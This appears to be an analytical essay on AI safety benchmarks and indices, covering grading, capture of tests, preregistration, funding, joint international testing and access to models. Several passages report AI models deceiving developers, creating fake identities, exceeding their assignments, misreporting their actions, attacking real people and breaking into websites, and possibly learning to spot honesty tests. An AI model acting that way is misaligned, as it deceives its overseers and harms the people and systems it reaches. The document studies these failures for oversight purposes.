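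System cards report how a particular model behaved in tests, while the index mostly grades what a company does and publishes. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. A company can therefore raise its grade without making any model safer. If the six areas count equally, improving its information sharing from D to B would add 0.33 points to its overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4. More openness is useful because it lets others find problems, but the higher grade would not mean that the company's models had fewer of them.

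From July 2025 to July 2026, Anthropic's overall safety score rose from 2.64 to 2.66, OpenAI's from 2.10 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind's from 1.76 to 2.01. These small changes may not mean much, because the earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used a different set of indicators. Meanwhile, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found all three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The scores rose even though these commitments are among the few that could stop a dangerous project.

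Companies have said little in public about their grades. After the December 2025 edition, the institute described their practices as "far short of emerging global standards" in a Reuters story (also on LexisNexis as *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*). Google DeepMind responded that it would keep improving safety as its models advanced, but did not promise a specific change.

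There is little evidence that the grades have changed what companies do. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the 2026 ranking, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so Meta would have gained one place even without improving. Law schools reacted to their rankings because applicants and trustees reacted to them. A grade of C is less of a threat to AI companies, unless their customers, investors or regulators begin to act on it.

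### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported that the launch was off, the company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assignment without checking back. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authority and the other whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

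These evaluations apparently measured more than capability. GPT-6.1 Astra should have been a major improvement on its predecessor, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), yet its safety results got worse. Kobie (2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*) quotes Jain describing a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. An agent that keeps trying after a website denies it access may finish more tasks, but it may also break into the site.

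The decision hurt OpenAI's business. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) points out that it came a day before the company's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He expected some people to call it a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive, but he notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

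### Why a costly result is more credible

A lab gains from publishing a good safety score whether or not its tests are strict, so outsiders learn little from the score about how strict the tests are. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab is strict and a 50 percent chance that it is lax. A strict lab withholds one model in ten for safety reasons and releases the rest with good scores. A lax lab withholds one in a hundred, citing safety but acting for some other reason, and also releases the rest with good scores. If the lab releases a model with good scores, the outsider should put the chance that it is strict at 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 percent. If the lab withholds a model and cites safety, that chance rises to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91 percent.

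The second figure depends on how often a lax lab would cite safety. If a delay cost it little, perhaps because the model was a commercial disappointment, it might cite safety for one model in 20. The chance that the lab is strict would then be only about 67 percent.

Withholding GPT-6.1 was a real but limited setback for OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Launching GPT-6.1 would also have been unusually risky at the time, because OpenAI had just admitted that its agents had broken into an Australian health statistics site and US government websites and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The alignment tests probably influenced the decision, since OpenAI gave up an expected improvement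 and described specific failures. But outsiders cannot know whether the same scores would have stopped a launch at a less risky time.

Outsiders also could not tell what safety level OpenAI required. GPT-6 Astra had met it and was already on sale when UK AISI reported that the model carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and attacked some targets that it had described as real. OpenAI may have judged the two models by different tests, or the new one may have been much worse, but nobody else could compare them without the scores and the required level.

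Outsiders also couldn't verify how OpenAI solved the problem. Further training may have made GPT-6.2 Astra more honest, or it may have taught the model to recognize typical honesty tests. The second possibility would resemble what happened with Huawei's version of DeepSeek's R1, which learned to handle plainly worded political questions but not disguised ones. Researchers can test GPT-6.2 Astra, but they can't measure how much it improved on GPT-6.1, because OpenAI never released the older model.

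## What protects a safety benchmark from capture

OpenAI set the safety level that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, kept the scores private and decided that a later model had passed. Outsiders have more reason to trust a safety benchmark if nobody with a stake in the result defines it, controls its data or decides whether its results are published. Outsiders also need access to the model, which a developer can refuse before release. Several safeguards can help, but each limits only some of these kinds of control.

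### Held-out and renewed questions

A held-out test, such as the hidden part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, stops a developer from training on the questions. But a sponsor can still choose the subject of the test or withhold a bad score.

Hidden questions can also leak during the test. Testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could keep a copy. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside audits, argues that the developer needs to keep its model private and the tester needs to keep its questions private, and that current methods mainly fall short in protecting the tester. A contract can forbid copying. A stronger method is to run the model and the questions together in a sealed computing environment that neither side can look into. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this purpose,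 according to NIST.

Testers also have to replace their questions, because a fixed test wears out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a model's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is bias (for instance from training on the test), ε is random error and B is the benchmark's validity. If B falls by half, the random part of the score doubles and its variance quadruples. A question separates the leading models best when its difficulty is close to the limit of what they can do, so B falls as models improve. New questions then have to be harder, and fewer experts can write them.

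This account fits mathematics benchmarks better than safety benchmarks. A test of whether an agent stays within its permissions doesn't have to be difficult, but it does have to look like real work, or the model may recognize it as a test. Safety testers therefore spend much of their money on realistic settings, which they have to replace once models learn to recognize them.

### Why good tests get too little money

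Whoever builds a good benchmark pays the whole cost, while regulators, customers and rival developers use the results for free. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a private producer keeps only a share α of the benchmark's total value to society, V. The best investment I for society maximizes V minus the cost, but the producer chooses I to maximize αV minus the cost.

Suppose a benchmark that costs I dollars to produce is worth V = 100√I dollars to society. Society gains the most when the last dollar invested adds one dollar of value. An extra dollar adds about 50/√I dollars, so the best investment is $2,500. The benchmark is then worth $5,000, for a net gain of $2,500. A producer that keeps a fifth of the value (α = 0.2) receives only about 10/√I dollars from an extra dollar, so it stops at $100. Its benchmark is worth $1,000, for a net gain of $900, which is $1,600 less than society could have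 gained.

In this example, a producer that kept 40 percent of the value would spend 400, four times as much. A government could also close the gap by paying 80 percent of the producer's costs. The producer would then compare a fifth of the value with a fifth of the cost and choose 2,500, as society would. Nobody knows how large α is for AI benchmarks, and Esposito and Zhang list this among the questions for future research.

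A developer can get more out of a benchmark by building one that flatters its own products. Esposito and Zhang therefore expect too few independent tests and too many flattering ones. They write the weight of question j as

ωj = ωj⁰ + λℓaj

where ωj⁰ is its original weight, ℓ is the effort a company puts into influencing the test, λ is how easily the designers give way, and aj shows whether the question favours that company. Choosing which questions to include has the same effect, since an excluded question has a weight of zero. The return on influence grows with λ and with the rewards for a high score. If a government starts to award contracts on the basis of an academic test, its designers should expect more lobbying even though the questions are the same.

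Esposito and Zhang use pay data for more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance to argue that good question writers are scarce. On average, these people earned 15 to 25 percent more per hour for AI training and evaluation work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data come from micro1, which sells this kind of expert work and benefits if customers think it is scarce. The data measure what clients paid, not whether expensive experts wrote better tests.

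### Publishing the method but not the questions

Esposito and Zhang distinguish between publishing a test's questions and publishing its procedures. Publishing live questions lets developers train on them. Disclosing who governs the test, how testers recruit experts and check for contamination, and when they retire old questions makes the testers accountable without helping anyone cheat. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute similarly advises testers to document their methods and uncertainty but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

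The distinction is useful, but Esposito and Zhang's equations do not prove it, because the researchers assume from the start that open procedures raise validity and open questions lower it. Their model also leaves out the mistakes that outsiders find by reading questions, such as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, and disputes over the expected answers in political tests. Releasing questions after they are retired helps with both, but too late for anyone who relied on the earlier scores.

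Esposito and Zhang's argument supports keeping the questions in the US government's classified hacking test secret, but not its procedures.

### Fixing the tests in advance

If a tester chooses which results to emphasize after seeing them, it can find a difference between two equally safe models. If each of ten independent tests has a 5 percent chance of showing a false difference, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. A tester can avoid this by publishing its tests, weights and planned analysis before it runs anything. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but such a commitment convinces outsiders only if they can see its contents and date.

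Medicine offers some evidence that committing to a measure in advance limits selective reporting. In 2015 the health researchers Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart and lung trials funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two did. Other changes in research may have contributed, but we would expect such a drop if researchers had previously picked their best results.

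Registration is cheap, but it doesn't stop a tester from choosing a biased set of tests. It can also make a tester slow to react. In 2026, UK AISI found that Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a security test. This was one of its most important findings of the year, but the test wasn't designed to measure it. Testers need to be able to report such surprises, as long as they say which measurements they had planned.

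### Separating the tester's money from the tested company

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

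The experiment shows that the terms auditors work under can change what they report, even when the pollution is easy to measure. Because it changed several things at once, it can't isolate the effect of the payment. A levy on AI developers could pay for testing in the same way, if an independent body collected the money and assigned the testers.

Separate funding reduces a company's influence, but the new funder may have interests too. The World Bank took no fees from companies for *Doing Business*, yet its member states pressured it. Separate funding also doesn't guarantee access. Gujarat's auditors could visit a factory and measure its chimney emissions, while an AI tester may depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model.

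### A legal duty to publish

California's 2025 frontier AI law, as enacted, requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and describes the role of outside evaluators. This makes it harder to hide a bad result, but the developer still chooses the tests and may redact trade secrets and security details. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach.

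Such a duty also needs enforcement. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing. Oxford researcher Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that sponsors had met the deadline for only 41 percent of 4,209 trials, and regulators had yet to fine anyone. AI laws cover fewer companies, so late reports should be easier to notice.

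News outlets say the White House halted CAISI's reports in June 2026. To prevent such a halt, Congress would have to require the government's own testers to publish by a set deadline. A law regulating developers would not have prevented it.

### Joint tests by several countries

If testers in several countries run the same test, one government cannot easily adjust the result. The main body for joint testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United Kingdom coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea,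 the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although it produces many of the strongest open-weight models.

Each government pays for its own institute. Canada, for example, is investing $50 million to expand its institute, according to ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*. The network has no power to demand models from developers, so its members rely on open models, paid services or their own agreements.

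*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom in early 2025. The testers gave translated prompts in ten languages to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. AI systems graded the answers, but people still needed to check the grading. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, so a test run only in English would have made the models look safer than they were for many users.

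A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. It focused on problems of method and did not try to rank models. The AI Security Institute lists participants from nine of the network's ten members, all except the United States. The American institute is also missing from the Australian list of participants in the language test. The network's joint tests in 2025 therefore included many countries, but not the two that produce most of the leading models.

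The United States and Britain have also tested models together. In December 2024 their institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release. In July 2026 the two institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which they compared with American models and with GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. They found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. It scored 32 percent on the test of attacks on browser software, where GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, and got six steps further on average in the simulated attack on a company network.

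Carnegie Mellon University developed the browser test and made it public, so others can check that result. The network simulation had no active defenders, so it is weak evidence about well-protected companies. The institutes did not name the American models in the main comparison and, because of Kimi K3's hosting setup, ran only some of their tests. British participation makes it less likely that Washington altered the scores, but the two governments are allies, have an interest in Chinese AI, and depend on the same American developers for early access to models. A Chinese or neutral partner would be better able to check for biases they share.

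Joint testing takes time because partners have to agree on prompts, software and grading rules. The network published its first guidance on these in 2026, nearly two years after it was founded.

### Checks against real incidents

A safety score is also a prediction about what a model will do in use. Suppose a test suggests that an agent will take a harmful action once in 100,000 tasks, and customers give it 10 million tasks a month. The developer should expect about 100 harmful actions a month. If it learns of 1,000, the test underestimated the rate by at least a factor of ten. If it learns of ten, the agent may be safer than expected, or 90 incidents may have gone unnoticed. Incident counts can therefore show that a score is too favorable, but they cannot easily confirm a good score because some incidents may never be reported.

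The check requires somebody to report incidents. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the British AI minister's September 2026 statement to Parliament, described several cases in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had reported these cases, although each had a reason to play down its own. UK AISI changed its testing procedures after disclosing its incident, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). That is encouraging, but a voluntary system reveals only the incidents that organizations notice and choose to disclose.

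The parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. Even if required by law, incident reporting works only after something has gone wrong.

### Who pays the testers and who can stop them

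The main testers depend on different people for money, models and permission to publish.

| Tester | Who pays | Who provides the models | Who can hold back results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | British government | Developers, voluntarily before release | British government |
| CAISI | US government | Developers, voluntarily before release | US government |
| MLCommons' AILuminate | A consortium whose members include AI companies | Mostly models already available to customers or for download | MLCommons |
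| METR | Mainly donors | Developers before release, public services afterwards | Sometimes the developer, by contract |
| Epoch AI | Donors and clients, including OpenAI | Mostly public services | Epoch AI, within its contracts |

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-funded public tester for which figures are available. It gives its budget as £66 million a year, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports a settlement of £240 million in 2025. The institute doesn't need developers' money, and it has published damaging findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But a company that dislikes a report can decline to submit its next model.

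CAISI's official description gives it a more openly national role. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the unit to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The unit's new name follows a September order to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The unit has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it renegotiated earlier ones to follow the commerce secretary's directives (CDO Magazine, 2026, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*). A tester with this role can still measure accurately, but other countries have reason to want another tester to check its results.

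AILuminate grades chatbots on how often they give harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons launched it in December 2024 with 12,000 hidden prompts and another 12,000 for practice. The benchmark compares each chatbot with a reference system built from small open-weight models. A chatbot gets "Very Good" if it gives harmful answers less than half as often as the reference, and "Good" if it gives them about as often.

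The grade therefore depends on the choice of reference. If a chatbot gives harmful answers 1.2 percent of the time and the reference does so 2 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.6 and the chatbot is "Good". If the reference did so 3 percent of the time, the ratio would be 0.4 and the same chatbot would be "Very Good". Google, Microsoft and Meta belong to MLCommons, so companies with chatbots to grade can help set such rules. At launch no chatbot got the top grade, "Excellent", which suggests that the members hadn't simply written themselves an easy test.

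METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though some have given it free access and computing credits. Relying on developers for access can still limit a financially independent tester. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Anthropic could likewise have vetoed METR's later review of Anthropic's risk report.

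Epoch AI can test most released models without the developers' permission, but it accepted OpenAI's funding for FrontierMath and agreed not to disclose it. Because Epoch mostly measures capability, its independence matters for safety mainly when someone uses its results to decide which models need closer testing.

### Seventeen days without early access

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on agreements that the British government has signed with developers, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere.

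That month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had reviewed them. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". The administration reversed its decision in October (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the length of the interruption at 17 days.

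Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts the September case as the second time in a month that Anthropic declined to submit a model. The first was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released some weeks after UK AISI disclosed the attacks by Mythos 5. The timing is consistent with Anthropic punishing a critic but does not prove this, and the institute's later access to Mythos 5.2 makes a lasting punishment unlikely.

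### Which safeguard stops which kind of capture

The table shows how far each safeguard limits a company or government that wants to control a safety benchmark.

| Safeguard | Control of the definition | Control of the data | Control of publication | Control of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out and renewed questions | No | Partly, by preventing training on the test | No | No |
| Tests fixed in advance | Partly, by preventing later changes | Partly, by preventing selective analysis | Partly, by making missing results visible | No |
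| Separate funding | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Legal duty to publish | No | No | Yes, with enforcement | No |
| Joint testing | Partly, because partners must agree | Yes, if partners can repeat the test | Partly, because more people know the result | No |
| Checks against incidents | Partly, by revealing dangers the test left out | Partly, by exposing scores that are too good | No | Only after release |

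None of these safeguards secures access to a model before its release. A safety benchmark can sometimes stay independent even when the tested company or a single government controls that access. UK AISI depended on developers' goodwill when it published findings about Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra that embarrassed both companies. Once a model is on sale or available for download, outsiders can usually test it without special access.

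The sceptic has a better case about unreleased models, where testing could still prevent harm. A company or government that decides which models a tester sees, for how long and with what information can influence the findings without altering a score. The tester may also soften a report to keep its access, and readers would have no way to notice. In July 2026 *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun to decide which companies and organizations could use the newest models, though the White House denied that it approved releases. If the same officials also control what their own testers publish, a foreign institute may be the only tester able to contradict them, but it needs their consent to see the model.

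A legal right of access would reduce this dependence. The British committee wants one, but notes that American and Chinese companies, which develop most of the leading models, are outside the UK's jurisdiction. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. A developer can avoid such a demand by keeping a model out of the EU, but it would lose a market of about 450 million people. That gives the Commission more leverage than a voluntary agreement gives UK AISI, although both the law and the agreement may fail to cover a model that a company uses only internally.
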